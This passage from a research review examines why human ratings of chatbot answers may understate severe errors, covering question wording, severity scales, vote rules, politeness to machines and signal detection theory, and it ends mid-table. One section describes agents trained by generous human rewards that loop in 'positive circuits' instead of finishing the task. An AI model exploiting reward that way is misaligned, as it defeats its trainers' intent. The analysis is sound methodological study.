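False alarms raise the reported error rate, which is a difficulty for the view that missed errors explain low rates. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, asked 124 crowdworkers to compare short AI-written hotel highlights with the hotels' descriptions and mark any errors. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks. Experts from the travel company that produced the highlights examined 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32.

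False alarms were more common when the hotel description was long. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked a detail as an error when they couldn't quickly find it in the description. In the assertiveness experiment, by contrast, workers seem to have accepted many facts that they hadn't checked. Evaluators may assume a detail is invented if they can't find it in a source, but accept a plausible one when they're judging from general knowledge. If so, poor checking better explains low error rates in open-ended chatbot answers than in summaries of a document.

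### Good scores for flawed answers

In *Plausibility as Failure*, three evaluators rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat in three rounds. Two analysts rated the same answers before studying the evaluators' forms. All five belonged to the research team. The first round used 10 prompts about real events, the second used 7 about everyday problems, and both used five-point scales. The third used 6 prompts designed to mislead the chatbots, and evaluators reported errors with a yes or no and a description.

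Oliveira and colleagues found that scores stayed mostly positive even when answers were biased, contradictory or outdated. Evaluators tended to reward long answers and long lists of references, whatever their quality. One prompt asked about changes to a UNESCO charter on AI education that didn't exist. Gemini pointed this out but then listed changes anyway, and none of the three evaluators reported the problem.

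The evaluators and analysts said the mental load was overwhelming, and Oliveira and colleagues describe a growing reliance on surface cues as the tasks became denser. This fits the idea that tired evaluators stop checking. But the prompts and forms changed between rounds, and the researchers didn't compare tired evaluators with fresh ones, so the study can't isolate the effect of fatigue. It also had only three evaluators and gives no overall rate of missed errors, so it is more useful as a collection of examples than as a measurement.

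Some of those examples fit softening better. In the first round, evaluators sometimes gave an answer a positive score but wrote a negative comment about it. They must have noticed the faults they described, even though their scores didn't reflect them. This is the reverse of the negative online reviews, in which people gave low scores but used many positive words.

Besides tact, the evaluators' confusion about the criteria on the form could explain the mismatch. For example, they treated a question about correctness as one about depth. Someone who thought an answer was accurate but too brief could therefore have given it a high score and still complained about the missing detail.

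## The view that the question and the scale produce the low rate

A rating form's questions and scale can lower the reported severe-error rate even if evaluators see every error and have no urge to be lenient. Two people with the same opinion of an answer may record different judgments if one has to rate whether it is harmful and the other whether it is safe, or if only one of their forms has a "critical" category above "major".

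Survey researchers have shown many times that wording changes answers, but mostly with questions about opinions. The best evidence on severity scales comes from machine translation. Few experiments change only the rating form while keeping the chatbot answers the same.

### Forbidding and not allowing

In 1941, Donald Rugg published an experiment on question polarity. He asked one group of people, "Do you think the government should allow public speeches against democracy?" He asked another group the same question with "forbid" instead of "allow". The share who said "no" to forbidding was 21 percentage points higher than the share who said "yes" to allowing, even though both answers mean that the government should permit the speeches.

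Many researchers repeated the experiment with other topics. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) describes a meta-analysis that confirmed the pattern on average, although the size of the effect varied greatly and some experiments showed the reverse. Survey researchers call the pattern nay-saying, because people say "no" to both versions of the question more often than they would if the two were equivalent.

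One possible explanation is that some people don't want to allow the speeches but find "forbid" too strong. They would answer "no" to both questions, which counts against the speeches when the question uses "allow" and in their favour when it uses "forbid".

The same could happen with chatbot answers. Suppose evaluators consider 3 of 100 answers harmful, 93 safe and 4 somewhere in between. From these same judgments, the question "Is this answer harmful?" gives an error rate of 3%, while "Is this answer safe?" gives 7% if the researchers count every "no" as an error. A yes/no flag for harmful advice is a negative question, so nay-saying would lower its error rate.

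### Twelve experiments on rating texts

Kamoen, who also worked on the hotel-review experiments, wanted to know whether such effects hold across studies. With Holleman and van den Bergh, she combined twelve experiments in which 1,619 Dutch speakers read a text and then rated it. The texts included an appeal to quit smoking, information about the healthcare system and a magazine for members of an epilepsy foundation. Each person received one of three versions of the questionnaire at random, except in one study that did not include the third version.

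- The positive version asked how far they agreed that the text was, for example, personal.
- The negative version asked how far they agreed that it was impersonal.
- The bipolar version asked them to place the text on a scale from impersonal to personal.

The experiments used up to 13 such word pairs. The master's students who ran the experiments chose their own topics, question order and scale length. The scale had seven points in ten studies and five in the other two. This made the test strict, because an effect had to hold across all these differences to show up overall.

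It did so for 5 of the 13 pairs. The table shows these five and three others. The researchers reversed the scores for negative questions, so a higher score always means a better opinion of the text.

| Word pair | Negative question | Positive question | Gap | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inviting/reluctant | 4.28 | 3.49 | 0.79 | Yes |
| Simple/complicated | 5.26 | 4.59 | 0.67 | Yes |
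| Personal/impersonal | 3.90 | 3.31 | 0.59 | Yes |
| Expert/amateur | 4.61 | 4.07 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Appealing/distant | 4.15 | 3.68 | 0.47 | Yes |
| Easy/difficult | 5.30 | 4.98 | 0.32 | No |
| Clear/unclear | 5.21 | 4.94 | 0.27 | No |
| Logical/illogical | 4.55 | 4.35 | 0.20 | No |

People judged a text to be more personal when asked how impersonal it was than when asked how personal it was. The average was higher with the negative question for all 13 pairs, though for eight of them the difference could be due to chance. Answers on the bipolar scale were mostly close to those on the positive scale.

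The gaps varied a lot between studies. For personal/impersonal, Kamoen and colleagues expect 80% of future studies to find a gap between −0.45 and 1.63 points on a scale of roughly seven points. If the gaps follow a bell curve, nearly a quarter of studies would find the opposite effect. A researcher therefore can't correct a set of ratings by subtracting the average gap of 0.59 points.

These experiments resemble the evaluation of chatbot answers in that people read an unfamiliar text and judged it on the spot. But extending the results from "impersonal" to "harmful" is an extrapolation. Whether a text feels personal is a matter of impression, and many texts fall somewhere between personal and impersonal. Whether a tenfold overdose is harmful is much less open to interpretation, so the wording may matter little for the most blatant errors. On the other hand, "harmful" is a more serious charge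 than "impersonal", and people may be more reluctant to agree with it.

### Why "no" comes easily

A widely used model of how people answer survey questions has four steps: interpreting the question, recalling what they know about the subject, forming a judgment and fitting that judgment to the available answers. If polarity affects the first three steps, the two questions lead people to different opinions, but if it affects only the last, people express the same opinion differently.

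In *Agree or Disagree?*, Kamoen, Holleman and colleagues (2011) gave 56 people a questionnaire about smoking policy and tracked the eye movements of 28 of them. On yes/no questions about new smoking rules, people gave the favourable answer 78% of the time when the question was worded positively and 82% when it was worded negatively. On questions about other measures against smoking, the figures were 61% and 73%.

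People took about as long to read negative questions the first time as positive ones, but they went back to the negative ones more often. Among questions about the new smoking rules, they reread 52% of the negative ones and 39% of the positive ones. Kamoen and colleagues concluded that people had formed their opinion without unusual difficulty and then struggled to fit it to "yes" or "no". The results for five-point questions fit this explanation less well, because one set showed a wording effect without extra rereading and the other showed extra rereading without a wording effect.

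A later experiment suggests why people settle on "no". In *Why are negative questions difficult to answer?*, Kamoen, Holleman and colleagues (2017) found that negative words took slightly longer to read at first, but the larger differences came later, when people reread negative questions longer and more often, particularly before answering "no". The researchers think "no" has a milder meaning after a negative question. Saying a book isn't bad commits the speaker to less than saying it is good, so people answer "no" fairly easily.

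An evaluator who says "no" to "Is this answer harmful?" may mean only that "harmful" is too strong a word, and the same person might readily deny that the answer is safe. The researcher then counts the answer as free of severe errors. In the data, this can look the same as softening a rating to spare someone's feelings, even if the evaluator had no such motive.

### When people prefer to say "yes"

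Other studies have found the opposite tendency, called yea-saying or acquiescence, in which people agree with a statement whether it is worded positively or negatively. In a 1967 study, O'Neill compared statements such as "Advertising results in better products for the public" with versions that said "poorer products". For most of the statements, people were more likely to agree with the positive version than to disagree with the negative one. In 1974, Falthzik and Jolson found the same for 7 of 12 statements about consumer issues, and in 1999, Javeline found it for five questions about politics and the economy.

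Yea-saying would raise the number of harm flags. An evaluator with this habit might say "yes" both when asked whether an answer is harmful and when asked whether it is safe. Asking whether answers are safe would then produce a lower error rate than asking whether they are harmful, the reverse of what nay-saying predicts.

Kamoen and colleagues suggest that the findings conflict because the studies differed in their topics, respondents, scales and word pairs, and because it was sometimes unclear which version of a question was the positive one. For example, Javeline asked whether it was a great fortune or a great misfortune that the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the end of something can sound negative. The twelve experiments on texts avoided this problem because their questions were always about something neutral, "the text". Their design is closer to an evaluation form, which gives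 some reason to expect nay-saying on such forms, but not enough to predict which way a particular question will shift a particular group of evaluators' answers.

### Most papers don't give the question

Readers can't allow for the wording of a question if they don't know it. *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?* (Schoch, Yang and Ji, 2020) examined a random sample of 81 papers on text generation from 2019 and 2020. Of the 51 that used human evaluation, only 8 (16%) gave the actual wording of the questions.

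Schoch and colleagues also describe how a form could favour the researchers' own system. The question "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" implies that A is more fluent. A neutral version is "How do sentence A and sentence B compare in terms of fluency?" Researchers might also illustrate good writing with examples that happen to resemble their own system's output, which evaluators would then use as the standard. These cases are all hypothetical. They weren't tested on evaluators, and Schoch and colleagues couldn't look for them in published studies because so few papers report their questions. Their paper shows only that framing could have affected published results without anyone noticing.

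*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 15 people rated, from 1 to 100, how harmful it would be to answer each request in two pairs that the researchers considered equivalent. In one pair, the first request asked how a security researcher would reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses without exploiting them. The second came from someone "studying penetration testing" who wanted detailed steps for the same thing. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points between the two versions, but the shift was statistically significant for only one pair.

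This is weak evidence that the wording of a form matters, because the researchers changed the request that people were rating and kept the question about harm the same. Asking for "detailed steps" may also be a real difference in the request. The survey did change another question, from "How much do you like this answer?" to "How much do you prefer this response?", but the paper reports no separate result for that change. Only about 13% of participants changed a rating by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with an average shift of 17.7.

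Ghafouri and colleagues also analysed a larger data set in which people had rated the same security requests. Among 90 people, the average ratings of the two wordings differed by only 1.1 points, but 22% of individuals gave ratings more than 30 points apart. One person gave 93 to one wording and 12 to the other. For another pair, about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the averages differed by 14.9 points.

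### Where a severity scale draws the line

A form with several grades of error gives raters more options than "yes" and "no", but someone has to decide where each grade begins. Machine translation researchers have worked on this for years, and many of them use a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which translators mark each error and label its type and severity. The points for each error add up to a score for the passage, with higher scores for worse translations.

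Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted the framework for a large study of news translations at Google:

| Label | Points recommended by the framework | Points in the Google study |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral or no error | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | 1 | 1, or 0.1 for punctuation |
| Major | 10 | 5 |
| Critical | 100 | Category dropped |
| Passage too garbled to mark separate errors | None | 25 |

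They dropped "critical" because whether an error is critical often depends on how people will use the translation. For example, a wrong number could be fatal in a prescription but only a nuisance in a football report. They expected the line between major and critical errors to be highly subjective for a broad mix of texts, whereas translators could more easily tell a real error from a small imperfection.

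That is a sensible choice for comparing translation systems, but it would hide the errors that matter most in medical advice. A lethal dosing error would add 5 points to the score, the same as five awkward phrases, while under the framework's original points it would have added up to 100. The researchers tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it best combined stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart, two aims unrelated to how much an error could hurt a reader.

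Removing a category also changes what a "severe-error rate" measures. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs contain a critical error and another 40 contain a major error but no critical one. With a "critical" category on the form, the severe-error rate is 1%. Without it, "major" becomes the worst category and the rate is 5% for the same outputs and evaluators. An extra category at the top also gives hesitant evaluators a milder option, since they can call a lethal error "major" and still feel that they have reported it.

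Translators may apply the same labels differently. In the Google study, they labelled 27% of mistranslations as major in English–German translations, but 72% in Chinese–English ones. Chinese–English translation is the harder task, so its errors may have been worse. But different people rated the two language pairs, and they may have used different thresholds for a major error. Among the six translators who rated the Chinese–English texts, the strictest gave an average of 6.27 penalty points and the most lenient 3.50, although their workloads were similar and covered the same systems.

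### How much the form can explain

A later translation study, *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), shows that results can vary a lot even when the form barely changes. It compared four sets of ratings of the same English–German translations. Two sets used versions of the MQM form. The other two used a simpler form, on which people marked minor and major errors without naming their type and then gave an overall score.

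| Form and group | Errors marked per passage | Share labelled major | Major errors per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler form, first group | 0.45 | 37% | 0.17 |
| Simpler form, second group | 1.00 | 32% | 0.32 |
| MQM, new ratings | 0.53 | 33% | 0.17 |
| MQM, earlier ratings | 3.37 | 33% | 1.11 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. One MQM group reported more than six times as many major errors as the other, and Kocmi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the raters. The form therefore can't be the main reason for the difference. It also can't explain the effect of tone in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, because crowdworkers answered the same questions about cautious and authoritative answers.

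The share of errors labelled major, however, hardly differed between the four groups. If the most thorough group had only found extra small errors that the others missed, its share of major errors should have been lower. Perhaps evaluators use "major" for roughly the worst third of the errors they mark. If so, the label reflects how an error ranks against the others on the page more than how dangerous it is to a reader. Four groups are too few to establish this.

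### What a majority vote does

The form also affects the result when evaluators' answers are combined. Suppose three evaluators each have an independent 40% chance of flagging a severe error. All three flag it 6.4% of the time (0.4³) and exactly two flag it 28.8% of the time (3 × 0.4² × 0.6), so a majority flags it about 35% of the time. Nobody flags it 21.6% of the time (0.6³), so at least one evaluator flags it about 78% of the time.

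Adding evaluators makes the majority less likely to flag the error. A majority of five flags it 32% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 25%. Majority voting amplifies whatever most evaluators tend to do, so it helps only when each evaluator has a better than even chance of flagging an error. When the chance is lower, the vote hides errors that individuals reported.

Counting every flag means including evaluators' false alarms. The next table uses a sample of 1,000 outputs, 50 of which contain a severe error, and assumes that each evaluator wrongly flags 2% of the other 950.

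| Rule for recording a severe error | Severe errors caught, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 950 | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator's flag | 20 | 19 | 3.9% |
| At least two of three | 18 | 1 | 1.9% |
| At least one of three | 39 | 56 | 9.5% |

The true rate is 5%. Depending on the rule, the same three evaluators can produce a rate less than half of that or nearly double it. If a specialist checked the 95 outputs with at least one flag and removed the false alarms, the rate would be 3.9%, which is still too low because 11 severe errors received no flag.

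Evaluators are unlikely to be fully independent. Some errors are easier to spot than others, so people tend to catch and miss the same ones. In the extreme case, all three flag the same 40% of errors and miss the rest. Every rule then catches 40%, and asking more people doesn't help.

The choice of panel also affects the result. Ghafouri and colleagues used the larger data set on harmful requests to simulate panels of five, counting a request as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50 out of 100. When they drew panels only from the more consistent half of the evaluators, 17 requests changed category compared with panels drawn from everyone. The consistent half also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. In these data, the erratic evaluators pulled the average towards "harmless", which suggests that their ratings don't simply cancel each other out. This doesn't prove that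 the higher ratings were right.

### Changing the form

Rating scales could use labels that describe an answer's consequences instead of labels that condemn it. An evaluator who hesitates to call an answer "unacceptable" may be willing to say that a reader who followed the advice could end up in hospital. The Google study defined a major error partly as one that may confuse or mislead the reader, and the BBC/EBU news study took a similar approach. Neither compared these definitions with harsher labels, so it's unknown whether they make evaluators more willing to report severe errors. The closest evidence is from staff appraisal. In the meta-analysis by Jawahar and Williams, raters using scales with described behaviours were almost no more lenient when ratings had consequences for staff, but only two studies used such scales. Evaluators would also need to know more about the subject to describe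 an answer's consequences.

Researchers can also split the evaluators at random, ask one half whether each answer is harmful and the other half whether it is safe, and publish both rates. Survey researchers have tested this design for decades, and it reliably shows how much the wording matters in a given study. It can also help to diagnose why a rate is low, but it doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth. Each evaluator should see only one version of the question. Some survey handbooks recommend mixing positive and negative questions, but Kamoen and colleagues advise against it when the answers will be combined into one measure, because the wording effect then adds noise.

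The main obstacle to testing this view is sample size. If one wording gives a severe-error rate of 3% and the other 5%, a study needs about 1,500 outputs per wording for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard test. The median evaluation in the survey by Mei and colleagues had 170 outputs in total. Having a separate group of raters for each wording rate the same outputs would reduce the number needed, but a small study would still detect only the largest effects.

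A third option is to score errors separately from merits. On a single scale, a helpful, well-organized answer with one dangerous sentence can get a middling score. Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Beyond Fluency*, which tested four language models on 31 questions about Saudi dialect and culture. Experts first listed what a correct answer should contain and assigned points to each item. Human scorers then awarded those points and subtracted penalties for any errors the model had introduced. An answer that earns 15 of 20 points but has 18 points of penalties scores −3, or −15%, compared with 75% without the penalties.

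Every model had at least one negative score. GPT-5.6 had the highest median, 61.5%, but also the worst single result, −44.8%. The method makes a seriously misleading answer visible if researchers publish the individual scores, not just the average. But the team, from the data company Perle, didn't compare the method with an ordinary form or measure how well the scorers agreed. The method also lets scorers give errors mild labels. The most common category, with 37% of the 466 errors, was "ambiguous framing", which covers answers that mislead without being outright false. Only 11% were "hallucinations", which covers invented or confidently false information. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues acknowledge that "ambiguous framing" depends most on the scorer's judgment. A scorer who hesitates to call something false could therefore easily choose it.

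Researchers have done more to test forms that make evaluators mark errors before giving a grade. An evaluator who has just highlighted a tenfold overdose will presumably find it harder to give the answer a middling score. The simpler form in the study by Kocmi and colleagues had evaluators mark errors first. It put 74 of 78 pairs of translation systems in the same order as the earlier, very thorough MQM ratings. The study's own new MQM ratings matched the earlier ones on just as many pairs but took longer. Scores that people gave without first marking errors matched the earlier ratings less often.

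The Google study supports the same conclusion. Professional translators preferred human translations to machine ones both when they gave a score from 0 to 6 and when they marked errors, but the gap was wider when they marked errors. Both studies measured how well a form separates better systems from worse ones, not whether marking errors first makes evaluators more likely to label a severe error as severe. Evaluators still choose a severity for each error they mark, so they can choose one that is too mild, and marking doesn't help with errors they don't notice.

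Finally, evaluators can say which of two outputs is better, so they don't have to use a harsh label. The main annual competition in machine translation relied on such comparisons from 2008 until 2017. They took less effort than separate scores for accuracy and fluency, and evaluators agreed with each other more. But comparisons alone give no error rate, and they don't stop people from being swayed by length, as the crowdworkers were in Wu and Aji's experiment. Researchers could get a rate by having evaluators compare every output with a reference answer that contains a known error, one just serious enough to count as severe, and counting how many outputs are judged worse. None of the studies described here tried this.

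## Whether people go easy on machines

Two small experiments in the 1990s suggested that people are polite to computers. Most evidence that people soften criticism, though, comes from situations where the criticism could hurt someone. Supervisors, for example, tend to rate employees more generously when pay depends on the rating. Evaluators may see no reason to be gentle with a chatbot, since it presumably has no feelings and earns no salary.

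### Asking on the same computer

Nass et al. (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, started from a habit people have with each other. If a teacher asks students how the lesson went, they answer more favourably than if somebody else asks, and their answers vary less. To test whether computers have the same effect, the researchers had 30 people do a task on a text-based computer and then rate its performance in one of three ways:

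- on the same computer
- on a different but identical computer
- on paper

People who answered on the same computer gave higher ratings than either of the other groups, and their ratings were more alike. A second experiment, with 30 people and computers that used a voice, had the same result.

In a short lesson, the computer showed participants 20 facts about American culture and then tested them with 12 questions. It gave everyone a score of eight correct answers and displayed praise for its own teaching, to make the polite response obvious. The text never used the word "I" or mentioned emotions. Nass and colleagues argued that people respond automatically to social cues from a computer, however much experience they have with computers, because the human brain evolved in a world where only living creatures behaved socially.

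Each group had only ten people. With groups that small, a difference has to be almost a full standard deviation to be statistically significant, so a significant result will look large even if the true effect is small. Nass and colleagues found differences of about one to two standard deviations, which are unusually large for social psychology.

### Later tests with computers, phones and robots

In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the text-based experiment with 132 people but left out the paper questionnaire. In the original, the combined ratings averaged 5.6 when people gave them on the same computer and 4.5 when they used the other one. In the replication, the average was 5.7 on both.

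Heyselaar suggests that people are polite only to technology that is new to them. In the early 1990s, even daily users mostly wrote documents and emails, and a computer that commented on their work was a novelty. Another possibility is that people now assume all computers are connected, so participants were polite on both. Both groups scored close to the original polite group, which fits this idea, but comparing students 30 years apart is weak evidence.

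The replication rules out an effect as large as the original one but not a small one, because its margin of error is about a third of a standard deviation in either direction. An effect the size of the leniency effect in staff appraisal, about a quarter of a standard deviation, would fall within that margin.

Experiments with other devices have mostly failed to find the effect:

- **Handheld computers.** *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply* reports a test in which 25 people used a handheld computer or an early smartphone. They mentioned fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present, the opposite of politeness.
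- **Smartphones.** In a 2018 experiment in Germany, 108 people took a lesson about Canada on a phone and then rated it on that phone, on another phone supplied by the researchers or on their own. Ratings on the first two didn't differ significantly. Ratings on people's own phones were lower than on the phone that had given the lesson, mainly among those who felt close to their own phone. The researchers suggest that loyalty to their own phone may have made these people harsher.
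- **Robots.** In an experiment published in 2020, 107 students at a German military university chatted with a humanoid robot for about a minute and a half. They then rated it aloud, with the questions coming from the same robot, a different robot or a tablet. Its average likability was 3.05, 2.78 and 3.09 out of 5, respectively. None of the differences from the first group was statistically significant, and ratings of the conversation showed no significant differences either.

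The robot experiment had two weaknesses as a test of softening. The conversation was pleasant, so people may have had little criticism to soften. The experiment was also designed to detect a medium to large effect. The researchers calculated that finding an effect of the size typical in social psychology would take about 222 people.

No published experiment appears to have repeated the comparison with a current chatbot. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will treat chatbots socially, because the technology is still new and gives stronger social cues than a desktop computer, but the study is about how people take a chatbot's perspective, not how they rate it. In a simple test, the chatbot itself could ask half the users for a rating after the same conversation, and a separate website could ask the other half.

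Even if the original result holds for chatbots, it would apply mainly to ratings that a chatbot requests in its own chat window. Evaluators who fill in a researcher's form are more like the people who answered on another computer or on paper, and those groups gave lower ratings.

### Praise for programs that were failing

Studies of people training software offer stronger evidence of generosity towards machines. The software, called an agent, tries actions and learns from the rewards and punishments a human trainer gives it.

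Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people train Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to bake a cake. Trainers could send Sophie a score between −1 and 1 at any time. On average, 69.8% of their scores were positive. Most trainers gave more positive than negative scores even in the first quarter of the training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. This counted against the researchers' initial explanation that Sophie had earned more praise by improving.

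Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found the same tendency in the records of 46 people who had trained other agents. Of these, 27 had taught an agent to play Tetris, and 19 had taught a simulated car to reach the top of a hill. All but one gave more reward than punishment in total, and the exception gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines a game, yet their trainers gave them more reward than punishment.

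This generosity can stop an agent from ever finishing its task. The agent chooses its actions to maximize the total reward it expects:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If an agent walks in circles and averages a reward of r per step, the total is r / (1 − γ).

Suppose a trainer gives an agent an average reward of 0.5 per step for walking in circles and 10 for stepping onto the goal, which ends the round. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, circling is worth 0.5 / 0.01 = 50, so an agent next to the goal will turn away from it. With γ = 0.7, circling is worth only about 1.7, and the agent will step onto the goal. With γ = 1, the value of circling has no upper limit, so no reward for the goal can be large enough. Knox and Stone call such loops "positive circuits".

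They tested this with computer models of how the 19 car trainers gave rewards. With γ = 1, agents that learned from these models performed as badly as possible in all 19 cases. The researchers watched five of these agents, and each was repeating a loop. In a second experiment, 42 people recruited online trained a simulated robot to cross a maze, with γ set to one of five values. The robot reached the goal less often at higher values of γ. The rewards from 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one loop that would have trapped a robot with γ = 1.

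### Encouragement or softening?

These trainers may have known how badly the agents were doing and praised them as a way of teaching. Several of Sophie's trainers told the researchers they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Others may have stopped punishing Sophie because it didn't visibly react.

Trainers also used rewards to give hints. The game let them attach a score to a particular object, and 15 of the 18 scored the empty bowl or baking tray while it was still on the shelf. Thomaz and colleagues interpret a positive score at that point as advice about what to pick up next, because it couldn't be praise for anything Sophie had done.

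Two later papers support the view that people use rewards to communicate. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* describes two experiments in which people trained virtual animals. A model in which a reward is a comment on an action fitted their feedback better than a model in which the learner tries to collect as much reward as possible. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue for the same view in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*.

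The maze experiment also suggests that trainers adapt their feedback to what works. Two thirds of them gave more reward than punishment, compared with 45 of the 46 earlier trainers. Those who mostly punished were concentrated at the higher values of γ, where generous rewards worked badly. One trainer said that the robot hardly responded to rewards and that only punishment worked. Someone who was just being polite would have had less reason to switch to punishment.

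A trainer gives a reward to change what the agent does next, whereas an evaluator gives a rating to record what a model has done. Praising a failing agent can therefore be sensible teaching, and it doesn't show that the same person would rate a severe error as minor. The studies are more relevant to evaluators who know that developers will use their ratings to train the model. Such an evaluator might give a poor answer a middling score because it was better than the previous one.

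### Whom an evaluator might be sparing

Evaluators who don't care about a machine's feelings may still care about the people who built it. In the robot experiment, the researchers asked participants whether they had thought about the programmer who might see their ratings, and the average answer was 2.54 on a five-point scale. When asked whether they had thought about "the human behind the machine", the average was 3.30. Answers to both questions varied widely, so at least some participants seem to have had a person in mind.

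The best evidence that people go easy on a machine in front of its developer is a 2012 experiment by Dell and colleagues, which Schoch and colleagues describe in their paper on the framing of evaluation questions. Participants compared interactive computer systems. When they knew that the interviewer had developed one of them, they were consistently more likely to say they preferred it, even when it was inferior. They probably wanted to please the interviewer, though some may have assumed that the developer's system had to be better.

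This evidence is closer to language model evaluation than most research on politeness, because people were judging technology and might disappoint its developer. But they were choosing between two systems rather than rating the severity of errors, and many evaluators never meet the researchers they work for. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to impress or appease an interviewer presented as human than a computer interviewer. A web form should therefore put evaluators under less pressure than a developer sitting across from them.

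Evaluators who have never met the developers may still be able to guess which system the developers favour. Schoch and colleagues imagine a researcher whose system ends every sentence with a full stop, and whose instructions say that full stops are more formal than exclamation marks. An evaluator could easily work out which sentences the researcher hopes will win. Crowdworkers have a further reason to choose those sentences, because the researcher pays them.

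An evaluator who works for the developer may also want to go easy on colleagues, as supervisors do with subordinates, or to avoid annoying a manager by delaying a release.

### Harsher judgments of AI-written text

Other research points in the opposite direction. People often judge a text more harshly when they believe that a machine wrote it.

For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which Raymond Queneau tells the same short story in 99 styles. They took 30 of these versions in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. Then 556 people compared five pairs each and chose the passage that better matched the style. One group saw no author labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw swapped labels.

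| Labels on the two passages | Share of choices that went to GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% |

Haverals and Martin measure the bias as the 13.7-percentage-point gap between the reversed and correct labels. The comparison between no labels and correct ones is more relevant to people who evaluate language models, because they usually know that a model wrote the text. Correct labels lowered GPT-4's share by 7.5 points compared with no labels. Presenting its work as human accounted for the other 6.2 points.

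Part of the effect may be due to Queneau's reputation, since the labels named him. The researchers also tested neutral labels, but only with language models as judges. The human participants were choosing between literary styles rather than looking for errors. People who find literary writing less convincing when they think a machine wrote it won't necessarily be stricter about a machine's factual errors, such as a wrong drug dose.

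Haverals and Martin also cite research on more practical writing. In studies of journalism and science communication, readers rated identical articles as less competent and trustworthy when they were labeled as machine-written. In another study, people found arguments by language models less convincing once they knew the source. This research is closer to evaluating chatbot answers, but it measures general impressions, not how severe people judge particular errors to be.

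If distrust affects error ratings, it might lead evaluators to check answers more carefully and find severe errors that others miss, which would make the reported error rate more accurate. It might instead lead them to mark errors on weaker evidence, and the resulting false alarms could hide the effect of softened ratings on the overall rate.

### When each tendency should prevail

People seem to rate a machine more generously when they have in mind a particular person who would welcome a good rating. They seem to be harsher when something reminds them that a machine did the work, especially if they can compare it with a human's. The table shows how this applies to common situations.

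| Situation | Likely direction | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer asks for the rating in person | Too favourable | The experiment by Dell and colleagues |
| Employees rate their own company's model | Too favourable | Staff appraisal, by analogy |
| Someone gives feedback to train the model | More praise than the performance deserves | Thomaz and colleagues; Knox and Stone |
| A chatbot asks for a rating in its own chat | Unclear | Nass et al. found politeness, but Heyselaar did not |
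| Evaluators compare labelled AI and human texts | Too harsh on the AI text | Haverals and Martin |
| Crowdworkers rate AI answers on an anonymous form | Little softening, perhaps some harshness | Failed replications and studies of labelled articles |

In the last situation, which is common in published research, politeness to the machine is a poor explanation for a low severe-error rate. Softening is harder to dismiss when a company publishes ratings by its own staff. Knowing that a model wrote the answers might make them harsher, but knowing that they are criticizing their own company's work might make them more lenient. None of these experiments measured which influence is stronger.

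Researchers can reduce the pressure on evaluators to be kind by having someone other than the developer run the evaluation and by hiding which company made each model. Hiding that a model wrote the text is harder, because many evaluators would recognize a chatbot's style even if researchers mixed in unlabeled human answers.

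## Telling a softened judgment from a missed error

When an evaluator calls a lethal dosing error "minor", the completed form doesn't show why. They may have wanted to spare a colleague, failed to realize how large the dose was, or found "harmful" too strong a word. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to compare how evaluators treat outputs with known errors with how they treat sound ones.

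### Ability and threshold

Signal detection theory is a standard way to tell a softened judgment from a missed error. Engineers first used it to describe how well an observer can distinguish a signal from background noise, and psychologists later applied it to human decisions. Huang and Ferreira (2020), in *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*, argue for applying it to judgments of whether sentences are acceptable. They point out that some people are reluctant to call any sentence unacceptable, while others reject anything that sounds slightly odd.

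The theory assumes that each output leaves the evaluator with an impression of how dangerous it is. Outputs with a severe error tend to leave a stronger impression than the others, but the impressions from the two groups overlap. In the simplest version, they follow two bell curves of equal width, one for each group. The evaluator records a severe error whenever the impression is stronger than a cut-off.

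Two quantities describe such an evaluator. Ability, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The response threshold, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the centres. If c is positive, the evaluator uses the severe label only when the evidence is stronger than it is at the midpoint.

Researchers can't see the impressions, but they can calculate both quantities from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the evaluator's sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of outputs without a severe error that they wrongly record as severe. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. With the midpoint at zero, the two centres lie at d′/2 and −d′/2, so:

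z(H) = d′/2 − c

z(F) = −d′/2 − c

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the ability, and adding them gives the threshold:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same formulas to study whether language models act when they should. The next table applies the formulas to three hypothetical evaluators.

| Evaluator | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Ability (d′) | Threshold (c) |
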